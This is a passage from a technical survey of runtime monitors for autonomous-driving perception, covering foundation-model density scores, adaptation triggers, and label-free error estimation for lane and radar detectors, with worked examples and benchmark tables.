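Normal driving varies less in simulation than on real roads. SelfOracle's autoencoders trained on ten laps of each track, and the researchers measured false alarms during normal driving on the same tracks in the same weather. On a real street, parked cars, shadows and roadworks change from day to day. Any of these changes could raise the reconstruction error without making driving harder, so the false alarm rate would probably be higher on a real road.

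Simulated weather is also simplified. The Udacity tests produced fog and rain by adding moving particles to the scene, and the rain in CARLA changed only the picture, not the grip of the tyres. On a real wet road a car needs longer to stop, so the warning has to come earlier. Real rain can also leave drops on the lens, and real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, an effect that added particles may not reproduce. Because the same software draws both the training images and the test conditions, a detector may learn to recognise how that software draws rain and still score perfectly in the simulator.

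Building the simulation from real camera recordings reduces the problem but adds another. Yu and colleagues used such scenes, which look clean along the route the original car drove. When the simulated car leaves that route, the software must render views the cameras never recorded, which causes visual errors. These errors raise SelfOracle's score and help it detect that the car is off course, but a real camera would not produce them.

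In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared simulated and real driving using a one-sixteenth-scale electric car and a detailed digital copy of it. Steering predictions were statistically indistinguishable between the two, but the paths driven and the networks' uncertainty differed. Corrupted images caused more frequent and more severe failures in the physical car than in simulation, while images designed to mislead the network caused fewer. An engineer who set an uncertainty threshold in the simulator would therefore have to check it again on the road. The timing of alerts on the road is also an issue in the US investigation of Tesla's visibility detector.

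## Measuring distance from the training data with general-purpose vision models

SelfOracle and DM score an image by how well an autoencoder trained on driving images reproduces it. A monitor can instead use a large vision model pretrained on a much broader collection of images. The model turns each image into a feature vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers that describes the image as a whole. The monitor stores the vectors of the perception network's training images and measures how far a new image's vector is from them.

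### How an image becomes a vector

CLIP learned from 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. One network turns the image into a vector, and another turns the text into a vector of the same length. Training moves each image vector closer to the vector of its own text and further from the vectors of other texts, so the image vector has to reflect what the text describes.

DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without text or labels. During training, two copies of the network receive different crops of the same image, and one copy predicts the other's output. Some patches of the image are also hidden, and the network predicts their features rather than their pixels.

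Pixel error depends on exact positions. Suppose a strip of railings has the brightness values 0, 10, 0, 10. If the camera moves sideways by one pixel, the strip becomes 10, 0, 10, 0, and every pixel is off by 10. A blank wall with a value of 5 everywhere would be off by only 5, so by pixel error the original strip is closer to the wall than to the shifted strip. Two crops of one picture differ in much the same way, and DINOv2's training makes their vectors more similar.

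*Subimage Overlap Prediction* (2026) describes this kind of training as learning semantic structure instead of pixel-perfect reconstruction. The features carry a lot of semantic content. In *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces DINOv2's successor, a segmentation decoder trained on the model's frozen features reached 63.0% mIoU on ADE20K, a varied collection of scenes, matching the best system in the comparison.

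A model can also learn to ignore changes in colour, contrast or sharpness, so a monitor that uses it may miss some changes that badly affect a perception network.

### Fitting a density to the training images

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues built a monitor of this kind in three steps:

1. Run the general-purpose model on every image that the perception network trained on, and store the vectors.
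2. Fit a density model, which gives high values where the stored vectors are crowded together and low values where they are sparse.
3. Compute the vector of each new image, and flag the image if the density there is below a threshold.

The monitor works without access to the perception network, which would suit a manufacturer that buys its perception software from a supplier, but setting the threshold requires a few familiar and shifted images.

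The simplest density model is a single Gaussian. If the stored vectors have mean μ and covariance Σ, the log-density of a vector *f* with *d* numbers is

$$\log p(f) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\bigl((2\pi)^d|\Sigma|\bigr)$$

Only the first term depends on the image. It is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which Denouden and colleagues applied to the codes of an autoencoder. A mixture model adds up *K* Gaussians, each with its own mean, covariance and weight $\pi_k$:

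$$p(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(f\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k), \qquad \sum_k \pi_k = 1$$

Suppose each image's vector has two numbers. Half the training images show city centres and cluster around (0, 0), while the other half show motorways and cluster around (6, 0). Within each group, both numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to all the images has its mean at (3, 0), with a variance of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. New images at (6, 0) and (3, 3) are both 3 units from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 0.95 and 3, which correctly ranks the second as farther from the training data.

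Under the same Gaussian, an image at (3, 0) counts as the most familiar, although hardly any training images lie near it. The mixture doesn't have this problem, because its density is 45 times higher at (6, 0) than at (3, 0) (0.080 versus 0.0018).

Real vectors are much longer, which limits how many Gaussians can be fitted to the data. With 1,024 numbers per vector, each Gaussian's mean and covariance contain 525,824 values to estimate, and Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images. Three Gaussians would get fewer than 1,000 images each on average, which is too few to compute an invertible Σ without further assumptions. Keser and colleagues chose *K* with the Akaike information criterion, which favours extra parameters only if they improve the fit enough.

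They also tried four other scores. Two use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors: one averages a new image's similarity to every training image, and the other measures its similarity to the mean vector. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the training vectors. A normalizing flow is a reversible network *g* that learns to reshape the training vectors into a standard normal distribution. Its log-density is

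$$\log p(f) = \log\mathcal{N}\bigl(g(f)\mid 0, I\bigr) + \log\lvert\det J\rvert$$

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *g*. The last term accounts for stretching: where the flow has to spread crowded vectors apart, the original density was high.

### Results for unfamiliar objects

The benchmark covers 19 versions of four models: CLIP, DINO, its successor DINOv2, and Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO comes from a different line of work than DINO and DINOv2. It is a text-guided object detector trained on images with labelled objects, so it isn't purely self-supervised.

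The researchers used two image collections for semantic shift. Lost and Found contains real road hazards, such as lost cargo, in German cities under conditions similar to those of Cityscapes. Bravo-Synobj consists of Cityscapes images to which a generative model added objects. The table shows the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of shifted images that the monitor missed when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

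| Vision model | Density model | Lost and Found | Inserted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | Flow | 0.95 (16%) | 0.99 (2%) |
| CLIP (ResNet-50x64) | Mixture | 0.94 (23%) | 0.94 (53%) |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | Mixture | 0.87 (45%) | 0.86 (59%) |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | Mixture | 0.86 (39%) | 0.82 (71%) |

The density model mattered as much as the vision model. On the inserted objects, Grounding DINO's AUROC was 0.61 with similarity to the mean vector, 0.76 with the mixture and 0.99 with the flow.

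The inserted objects are a strict test in one respect, because the background is an ordinary Cityscapes street. But generative editing can leave faint traces in an image's texture, and the flow may be responding to those as well as to the objects. Lost and Found is probably a better test of how monitors handle real hazards, and the best monitor still missed about one image in six on that dataset.

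Features from a narrower model did worse. When the researchers replaced the general-purpose vectors with codes from autoencoders they had trained on Cityscapes, the best AUROC on Lost and Found was 0.77. They did not test reconstruction error in this experiment.

### Results for weather and light

The covariate shift tests used Cityscapes images with artificial fog, lens flare and rain added, and ACDC images with real weather. In the ACDC tests, the familiar images came from the same collection and showed the same places in clear conditions, so a different city or camera could not explain the results. The table gives the share of shifted images missed with the flow, again at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

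| Condition | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 52% | 83% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 9% | 54% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% | 33% | 80% |
| Artificial rain | 0% | 4% | 0% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 35% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 34% | 28% |

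Real rain was much harder to detect than artificial rain. The artificial images have drops on the lens, while Keser and colleagues describe ACDC's rain images as mostly showing wet roads after the rain has stopped. DINOv2 did poorly on both real and artificial fog. Its training data included Cityscapes and ACDC, so training on the test images evidently didn't help it much.

Broad training seems to matter less for weather than for objects. With the mixture model, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, had an AUROC of 0.92 in dense fog, compared with 0.85 for CLIP's ResNet-50. On Lost and Found, the ImageNet model had 0.76 and CLIP's had 0.90. A score computed from gradients inside the segmentation network reached 0.98 in dense fog and 0.99 in artificial rain, but its 0.45 on the inserted objects was worse than guessing.

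Most versions in the main comparison missed almost nothing when both kinds of shift occurred together, as on Indian roads. The Indian images also come from different cameras, so this result is weak evidence of how well the versions detect a change in streets alone.

Grounding DINO's Swin-B version processed 16 full-size images a second on a data-centre graphics card, and CLIP's versions processed 31 to 63. A monitor could also skip frames, since weather changes slowly.

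### An AUROC of 82.83% on the road

In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) also treated ACDC's normal driving images as familiar and its adverse ones as shifted. They reached an AUROC of 82.83% using DINOv2 without further training.

S-PUNA starts with known normal images and an unlabelled pool of normal and shifted images. It provisionally labels the pool images closest to the known normal ones as normal and the most distant as shifted. It then labels more images in rounds, ranking each by the difference between its average distances to the two groups, and finally trains a small classifier on the resulting labels. A manufacturer would therefore need recordings that already included bad weather, though nobody would have to label them. The share of shifted images in the pool also affects performance.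 In tests on ordinary photographs, the average AUROC was 98.2% when half the pool was shifted and 91.6% when only 5% was.

The added complexity brought no obvious gain on ACDC. With the same version of DINOv2, the plain density scores of Keser and colleagues averaged 0.82 with the mixture and 0.84 with the flow over the four conditions. With CLIP's largest ResNet, the mixture averaged 0.96. The two experiments may have divided the images differently, but choosing a better vision model looks more promising than using DINOv2 in a more elaborate way.

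An AUROC of 82.83% doesn't fix the number of false alarms, but we can estimate that number if both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and δ is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. Here δ is about 1.34. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal frames would catch about 38% of adverse ones, and one that flags 1% would catch about 16%. At ten frames a second, those false flags would number 1,800 and 360 an hour. Catching 95% of adverse frames would mean flagging about 62% of normal ones.

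No vehicle could respond to single frames on that basis. Averaging nine independent scores would triple δ and allow the monitor to detect about 95% of bad weather while flagging 1% of normal averages. But the scores would have to come from well-separated moments, because neighbouring frames are not independent.

Gabetni and colleagues took their features from the sixth block of the network because middle layers detected covariate shift better than the last one. Their measurements on photographs with a different vision model suggest a reason. In the sixth block, mildly corrupted photographs were about twice as far from the originals (a cosine distance of 0.071) as drawings and other renderings of the same kinds of object (0.037). In the last layer, the renderings were farther away (0.344) than the corrupted photographs (0.215). Later layers apparently respond more to the kind of picture and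 less to its quality. This may also have helped Grounding DINO, because Keser and colleagues took its features from the last three layers.

### Comparing whole batches

Hodge and colleagues want monitors to detect shifts in the data as a whole as well as odd single images. The Fréchet distance does this for feature vectors. *Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?* (2026) applies it to DINOv2 features of microscope images, fitting a Gaussian to each of two sets and computing

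$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\bigl(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\right)$$

For one-dimensional vectors, the Fréchet distance reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. Suppose the training images have mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and a rainy drive has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Nearly every frame of the drive lies well within the training range, but the distance is 1 + 4 = 5, mostly because the frames vary less than the training images. Any short trip varies less than a training set collected in many places, so a car would have to compare the distance with those of ordinary trips of the same length.

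### Adapting a robot's segmentation model

A mismatch score can also trigger a change to the perception model. *When to Adapt* (Antonazzi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation model and a library of 1,626 adapters, small sets of extra weights that each tune the model for one environment. An earlier method, SemLA, compares each frame's CLIP vector with the average vector of each adapter's training images, then merges the closest adapters into the model. Doing this for every frame is slow, so the researchers looked for signs that the model needed a new selection of adapters.

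They used three signals:

- *S*₁ detects visual change. It compares each frame's CLIP vector with a running average of earlier ones, and is 1 after the difference has risen sharply and begun to settle.
- *S*₂ measures the fit of the loaded adapters. It divides the current distance to the nearest loaded adapter by the distance just after the last adaptation.
- *S*₃ measures drift in the objects seen. It averages the change in the mix of predicted objects and the share of common classes that are new.

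The robot adapts according to the rule

$$\text{adapt if}\quad\begin{cases}S_2>2 \ \text{ or }\ S_3>0.15 & \text{when } S_1=1\\ S_2>2 \ \text{ and }\ S_3>0.15 & \text{when } S_1=0\end{cases}$$

so at least two signals must always agree. Suppose the distance to the nearest adapter has grown from 0.10 to 0.15, which makes *S*₂ 1.5. The mix of objects has drifted by 0.10 and two of eight common classes are new, so *S*₃ is (0.10 + 0.25)/2 = 0.175. The robot adapts if the view has also changed, and otherwise keeps its adapters.

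The researchers tested the rule on 50 sequences of 16 indoor and outdoor environments, including ACDC, and always removed the adapter trained on the current environment.

| When the model adapts | mIoU | Adaptations per environment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 38.6% | 0 |
| When prediction entropy changes | 38.4% | 0.3 |
| When average features change | 41.8% | 0.5 |
| Every 120 frames | 43.9% | 4.3 |
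| When the three signals agree | 44.8% | 3.9 |
| Every frame | 46.2% | 518 |

Using the combined signals to decide when to adapt kept 6.2 of the 7.6 points gained by adapting at every frame, with less than 1% of the adaptations. Adapting on a simple timer kept 5.3 points, so infrequent adaptation is enough to keep most of the gain, and better timing adds about a point. The researchers set the timer to match their method's number of adaptations, which a robot's designer could not do in advance. Prediction entropy, a measure of the model's own uncertainty, triggered a few adaptations at the start and then almost none.

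On the robot's onboard computer, each adaptation took about 0.55 seconds at full power. With small models, the system processed 4.2 frames per second using the three signals and 1.3 when it adapted at every frame. Both rates would be too slow for a car in traffic.

On a recorded tour of a university campus, *S*₁ fired 42 times in 2,735 frames, and the other signals confirmed 12 of them. The 12 adaptations would have added 7 seconds of computation, compared with 25 minutes for adapting at every frame. Antonazzi and colleagues count the other 30 as false positives, but they did not report segmentation accuracy on the campus, so some may have been useful warnings. They also had to lower the *S*₂ threshold from 2 to 1.5 because images from the new camera were farther from every adapter to begin with, and the ratio never reached 2.

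A monitor that triggers adaptation can be much less precise than one that alerts a driver, because a needless adaptation takes the robot only about half a second.

### One score for every perception network

The main objection to these monitors is that their scores don't depend on the perception network. Two networks trained on the same images get identical warnings, however differently they perform. On ACDC's nighttime images, Bai and colleagues' network had more than twice the mIoU of the 2018 method, so a warning that is essential for the 2018 method could be unnecessary for theirs.

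The score can also be more sensitive to conditions that harm the monitored network less. Grounding DINO with the flow missed 8% of ACDC's fog images and 35% of its rain images, but the network of Bai and colleagues did better in fog than in rain. The score may also fail to detect a change that affects only the monitored network. If a software update slightly altered the camera's colours, for example, CLIP's vectors might barely change while a small segmentation network lost accuracy.

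Keser and colleagues tested how closely their score tracks segmentation errors. They took three networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on images of Indian roads, then ranked the images by Grounding DINO's density and kept only the most familiar ones.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
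| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

The mIoU rose for every network, so images far from the training data tend to be harder to segment. But discarding three-quarters of the images raised the mIoU by only four to six points. At the threshold used in the earlier tests, the monitor flagged almost every Indian image, including those the networks segmented well.

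One way to narrow the gap is to build the perception network on the same general-purpose model as the monitor, so that both use the same features, but this may reduce accuracy. *U-SEG* (2026) reports that segmentation networks built on DINOv2 performed worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on Cityscapes despite many attempts to improve them, and that in many tests, including failure detection, another backbone did as well or better. The paper attributes this to the lack of variety in Cityscapes, since even a small DINOv2 easily beat the ResNet-50 on ADE20K.

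Another option is to fit the density only to training images that the monitored network gets right, which Guérin and colleagues found improved their monitors. Those monitors used the network's features or outputs, but the same filter would work with CLIP's vectors, and it would make the score depend at least partly on the monitored network.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors of operating conditions, of distance from the training data, and of the model's own errors. A density score measures only the second. It could catch kinds of input that nobody anticipated when defining the operating conditions, while a separate monitor looks for the model's errors on familiar streets.

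Using the monitored network's own features removes the difference between the two models, but it doesn't guarantee that distance predicts error. Advani and colleagues, who found that novelty could not predict planning failures on nuScenes, ran the same test on LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images. They counted a frame as a failure if the matched lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. The density of the network's own features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73, depending on the features used. Training a monitor on labelled failures raised this to 0.78. A monitor that used only the predicted lanes reached 0.83, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve it.

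## Estimating the error rate of lane and radar detectors from their outputs

A monitor can also estimate a model's error rate from the model's own answers, without a test task or a second vision model. Most perception networks give each answer a confidence between 0 and 1, which should equal the chance that the answer is right. If it did, answers with an average confidence of 0.9 would be 90% correct. The simplest estimator, called average confidence, uses that average as its estimate of accuracy.

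Networks tend to become overconfident in a new domain, which makes this estimate too high. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, or ATC. It uses labelled images from the source domain to find a threshold *t* such that the share of answers above *t* equals the model's accuracy there. In a new domain, the share of answers above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy. If $q_i$ is the confidence of the *i*-th of *N* answers, the two estimates are

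$$\hat a_{\text{AC}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} q_i, \qquad \hat a_{\text{ATC}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\,[q_i>t]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives ten answers at home and ten in a new place:

| | Confidence in each answer | Average | Above 0.7 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.80 | 8 | 8 |
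| New place | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.65, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.76 | 6 | 5 |

In the original environment, both methods correctly estimate the model's accuracy at 80%. In the new environment, its accuracy falls to 50%, but its average confidence barely drops, so the average-confidence method estimates 76%. ATC's estimate of 60% is closer because it counts each low-confidence prediction as a full error.

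The threshold doesn't always help. If the model's confidence in the three answers at 0.65, 0.65 and 0.60 had been 0.80 instead, ATC would have predicted 90% accuracy, and average confidence would have predicted 81%. A threshold keeps most small changes in confidence from affecting the estimate, but it can exaggerate the effect of changes that move an answer across it.

### Lane detection on OpenLane

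Wu and colleagues adapted five estimators from image classification to lane detection. Their detector, CLRNet, outputs a set of lanes for each image, with a confidence for each lane. The accuracy measure is the F1 score, which for *TP* correct lanes, *FP* false ones and *FN* missed ones is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

A predicted lane is correct if it overlaps a labelled one by enough, typically an intersection over union of 0.5.

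Besides average confidence and ATC, the researchers tried difference of confidence, which measures the gap between confidence and F1 on source-domain data and applies the same correction in other domains. The other two estimators each predict F1 from a single number, using a straight line fitted to source-domain data. One uses the Fréchet distance between the features of the predicted lanes and the training lanes. The other uses an energy score, computed from the detector's raw outputs before they become probabilities.

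OpenLane is a collection of labelled driving video with tags for scene, weather and time of day. The researchers trained one detector on residential areas, one on clear weather and one on daytime. The residential detector scored an F1 of 60% on new residential images, 60% on highways and 57% in suburbs, but only 41% on urban streets and 37% in parking lots. The clear-weather detector scored 61% in clear weather, 47% in rain and 63% in fog. The daytime detector scored 63% by day, 61% at night and 56% at dawn or dusk. A monitor that flagged unfamiliar-looking images would probably have raised alarms in fog and at night, although the detectors' scores there were within two points of those in their training conditions.

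The table shows each estimator's average error in percentage points of F1, measured on video segments of about 200 frames. The last column is the rank correlation between predicted and true F1, averaged over the ten new domains.

| Estimator | Scene | Weather | Hour | All ten domains | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanePerf | 12.8 | 10.8 | 11.6 | 11.7 | 0.727 |
| Average confidence | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.669 |
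| Fréchet distance | 16.9 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 16.8 | 0.628 |
| Difference of confidence | 20.7 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 17.6 | 0.669 |
| ATC | 17.0 | 21.0 | 15.8 | 18.3 | 0.635 |
| Energy | 21.5 | 21.7 | 20.1 | 21.3 | 0.559 |

Average confidence beat the four more elaborate adaptations. Wu and colleagues attribute this to calibration on the source domain, which overfits the corrections to that domain. Every method did badly in parking lots, where even the best was off by 18.8 points.

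In lane detection, average confidence does not account for lanes the detector misses, because those lanes have no confidence score. If a road has four lanes and the detector correctly reports only one, with a confidence of 0.9, average confidence predicts an F1 of 90%, but the true F1 is 2/(2 + 0 + 3) = 40%. The detector also discards lanes with a confidence below 0.4, so average confidence cannot predict an F1 below 40% unless no lanes remain, in which case the researchers set the average to zero.

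LanePerf, the researchers' own method, addresses this by also using information about the scene. A small network, trained on labelled source-domain video, predicts F1 from CLIP's feature vector for the image and the averaged features of the predicted lanes. If the detector predicts no lanes, a learned placeholder replaces their features. In one example, the car was turning and there were no lanes to find. Average confidence gave an estimate of zero, while LanePerf's estimate was closer to the true score.

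LanePerf had the lowest error in eight of the ten domains. With the lane features removed and only CLIP's image features left, it did worse than the average-confidence method. This supports the objection to monitors that measure only how unfamiliar an image is, because the lane detector's behaviour provided information that the image features did not.

LanePerf's average error of 11.7 points is nearly as large as the 14-point drop from clear weather to rain. The method could help engineers decide which of thousands of recorded segments to label first, but its estimate for a single segment is a weak basis for deciding whether a lane-keeping system should stay on.

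### Correcting each class separately

Correcting the confidence of every class by the same amount can hide large errors in the rare classes. Suppose a model labels 90 images as cars with an average confidence of 0.95 and 10 as bicycles with an average of 0.60, and 90% of the labels in each group are right. The overall average is 0.915, so subtracting 0.015 from every confidence gives the correct accuracy of 90%. In a city where the model labels half the images as bicycles, the same correction gives an estimate of 76%, although the model is still 90% accurate. Correcting cars and bicycles separately would still give 90%.

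Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested this idea on ordinary photographs and medical images. They fitted each correction twice, once for all classes together and once separately for each predicted class. The table shows the average error in predicted accuracy, in percentage points, across three classification tasks. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before they become probabilities, which changes the confidences but not the chosen class.

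| Correction | One for all classes | One per class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Difference of confidence | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 4.45 | 2.93 |

The benefit was much larger in segmentation, where background fills most of the image and dominates any overall correction. Separate corrections reduced the average error in the predicted Dice score from 12.88 to 4.73 points for heart scans, and from 15.41 to 4.69 points for three-dimensional scans of the prostate and brain. Street scenes have a similar imbalance, with far more road pixels than pedestrian pixels.

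These results also reverse the estimators' ranking from lane detection. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal classes, uncorrected average confidence was off by 32.6 points and ATC by 4.1. An engineer therefore can't choose an estimator from its record on a different task. One likely reason for the difference is that a lane detector can miss a lane, while a classifier always gives an answer.

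Li and colleagues usually got their best results by averaging several corrected confidence scores. This reduced the error in predicted accuracy to 3.09 points, from 4.86 for the best existing method. But they used a different combination for each task and metric, and a new user would have to choose one too. Most of the 197 shifts in the classification tests were artificial corruptions, and only 7 were skin images from other institutions.

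The researchers designed the method for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner. They advise against relying on it when the validation and test images come from different populations. In driving, it would therefore suit a change of camera better than a move from Germany to India, but the experiments included no driving data.

### Radar detection in changing seas

Ship and coastal radars have the same problem as cameras in new weather. A network trained in calm seas may mistake a buoy for clutter, the echoes from waves, when the sea is rough. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed why error rates estimated from average confidence are too low and how a comparison with the training labels can correct the estimate.

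Average confidence in effect compares each output with the label the detector itself chose. If the detector gives clutter a probability of 0.9, it chooses clutter, and the estimated chance of error is 0.1, the lowest any label could give. If the detector starts confidently calling everything clutter, the estimated error rate stays low.

The researchers' method, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), uses labels in the proportions found in training. It gives each output one label from this fixed supply, in whatever way makes the total cost lowest:

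$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{POT}}=\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-p_i(y_{\pi(i)})\bigr)$$

Here $y_{\pi(i)}$ is the label assigned to output *i*, and $p_i(y)$ is the probability the detector gave to label *y*. This minimum is an earth mover's distance, which DM applies to histograms of PSNR.

Suppose half the training echoes came from targets. In a rough sea, the detector labels nine of ten echoes as clutter and one as a target, each with a confidence of 0.9. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 10%. POT instead assigns five clutter labels and five target labels to the ten echoes, to match the training proportions. Six of these labels agree with the detector's, and each adds 0.1 to the total error. The other four are target labels assigned to echoes the detector labeled clutter, and each adds 0.9. The estimated error rate is therefore (0.6 + 3.6)/10 = 42%. If five of the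 ten echoes are targets, the detector has missed at least four, so the true error rate is at least 40%.

A second version, TPOT, limits the effect of extreme values by using the share of costs above a threshold instead of their average. Like ATC, it sets the threshold on labelled source data so that this share matches the known error rate. With a threshold of 0.5, it would estimate 40% in this example. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, had already traced low error estimates to the difference between predicted and true label proportions, and the two radar estimators use the same formulas.

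Zang and colleagues tested the method on recordings from a radar at Yantai, on China's coast. Over about three days in November 2022, the radar made 71 recordings of 65.5 seconds each, in seas from calm to rough. The targets were two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated target whose echoes the researchers added to the data. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and tested each on the other 70.

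The table shows the average difference between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points. The researchers first averaged within bands of true error rate and then across the bands, so that a few severe failures counted as much as many mild ones.

| Estimator | Target or clutter | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Difference of confidence | 31.5 | 35.1 |
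| ATC | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| POT | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| TPOT | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The confidence-based methods were least accurate when the detector was failing badly, which is when an operator most needs an accurate estimate. Optimal transport greatly improved the estimates, but the test favored it because the class proportions probably changed little. The same radar observed the same buoys for three days, and the researchers added one of the targets themselves.

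If the proportions do change, the method can raise a false alarm. Suppose that in the example there was only one target among the ten echoes, and the detector found it. All its answers are then right, but the outputs are the same as before, so POT still estimates an error rate of 42%. This problem would be common in cars. A monitor trained on city streets could wrongly indicate that the network was missing pedestrians on a motorway that had none.

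### Disagreement under Monte Carlo dropout

A model's outputs can also show how stable its predictions are. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) measured this stability in segmentation with Monte Carlo dropout, which reruns the network with random units switched off. It added dropout to an already trained network, which avoided retraining.

In each run, every pixel gets one class, which counts as a vote. If $h_i$ of *n* runs vote for class *i*, the pixel's uncertainty is

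$$u=1-\frac{\exp(h_{\max}/n)}{\sum_{i:\,h_i>0}\exp(h_i/n)}$$

where $h_{\max}$ is the number of votes for the most popular class. Five votes for road give an uncertainty of 0. Four for road and one for pavement give 0.35, and a split of three to two gives 0.45. The image's score is the average over its pixels. The formula reacts strongly to any disagreement at all, as even one dissenting vote in 100 gives 0.27. The score therefore depends largely on how many pixels ever change class.

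The researchers first tried the score on handwritten digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. The classifier's accuracy fell by over 90%, but its confidence fell by only 14%. They then trained segmentation networks on daytime or clear-weather images from Berkeley DeepDrive and tested them in other conditions, with five runs per image. The rank correlation between uncertainty and true error was 0.68 by day, 0.77 at night, 0.68 at dawn, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow.

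These figures are encouraging because the images were real and had no artificial noise. On undisturbed images from Lindau, the reconstruction decoder's score had almost no correlation with accuracy. But a rank correlation shows only that more uncertain images tend to have more errors. Estimating an error rate would require another calibration step on labelled images. Vogt and colleagues infer from correlations below 1 that their score underestimates the error, but a correlation cannot show whether a score is too high or too low.

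The main drawback is that five runs per frame take about five times as much computing time as one. To reduce this, the researchers run the network once per frame, with different units switched off each time, and compare the outputs across neighbouring frames. For three consecutive frames, this takes three runs instead of nine. They also found that switching off up to 40% of the units raised the segmentation error by less than one percentage point. The car could therefore use the same run for driving and monitoring, with almost no extra computation.

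The version that needs less computation compares successive frames, so movement in the scene also affects its score. At 30 frames a second, the average uncertainty was 0.033 across three frames, compared with 0.022 for three runs on a single frame. Across nine frames it was 0.065, compared with 0.035 for nine runs on one frame. At 100 km/h a car moves over seven metres between the first and last of nine frames, so speeding up could raise the score even if the segmentation stayed equally good. The video had no labels, so the experiment did not show whether the multi-frame score tracks errors as well as the single-frame score.

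### Why outputs alone cannot settle the error rate

These estimators all use only the model, its labelled source data and unlabelled images or radar echoes from the new domain. If two possible environments would produce the same inputs but have different correct labels, an estimator must give the same result for both.

Zang and colleagues mention swapped classes as a case their method may not detect. Suppose that 50% of echoes are clutter, 25% come from buoys and 25% from ships, both in training and at sea. In a new sea state, the detector labels every buoy a ship and every ship a buoy, with a confidence of 0.98 in every answer. The predicted proportions still match those in training, so POT can assign each output the label the detector chose. It therefore estimates an error rate of 2%, as does average confidence, although the true rate is 50%.

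In a second world, the echoes are the same but the detector's labels are all correct. Any label-free estimator gives the same figure in both worlds, although the true error rate is 50% in the first and 0% in the second. An estimate of 25% would be off by 25 points in each. More data cannot help, because the data have the same distribution in both worlds. A milder version of this problem can occur on a road where workers have replaced a lane marking without fully removing the old one. The old line may look the same in the image whether or not it still marks a lane.

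Garg and colleagues proved that accuracy in a new domain cannot be determined without assumptions about how the domains differ. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies similar reasoning to systems that output a set of possible classes, which should include the right one at a guaranteed rate for each class. Unlabelled inputs alone cannot support such a guarantee because they do not restrict which labels are correct.

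The limit also covers reconstruction error and rotation prediction, which likewise use no labels from the new domain. Each method gets round it by assuming that something stays the same:

| Estimator | What has to hold in the new domain |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | Average confidence equals the share of right answers |
| Difference of confidence | The gap between confidence and accuracy is the same as at home |
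| ATC | The share of answers above the home threshold still equals the accuracy |
| Separate correction per class | For each predicted class, confidence relates to accuracy as it did at home |
| POT and TPOT | Classes occur in their training proportions, and errors change the predicted proportions or lower the confidence |
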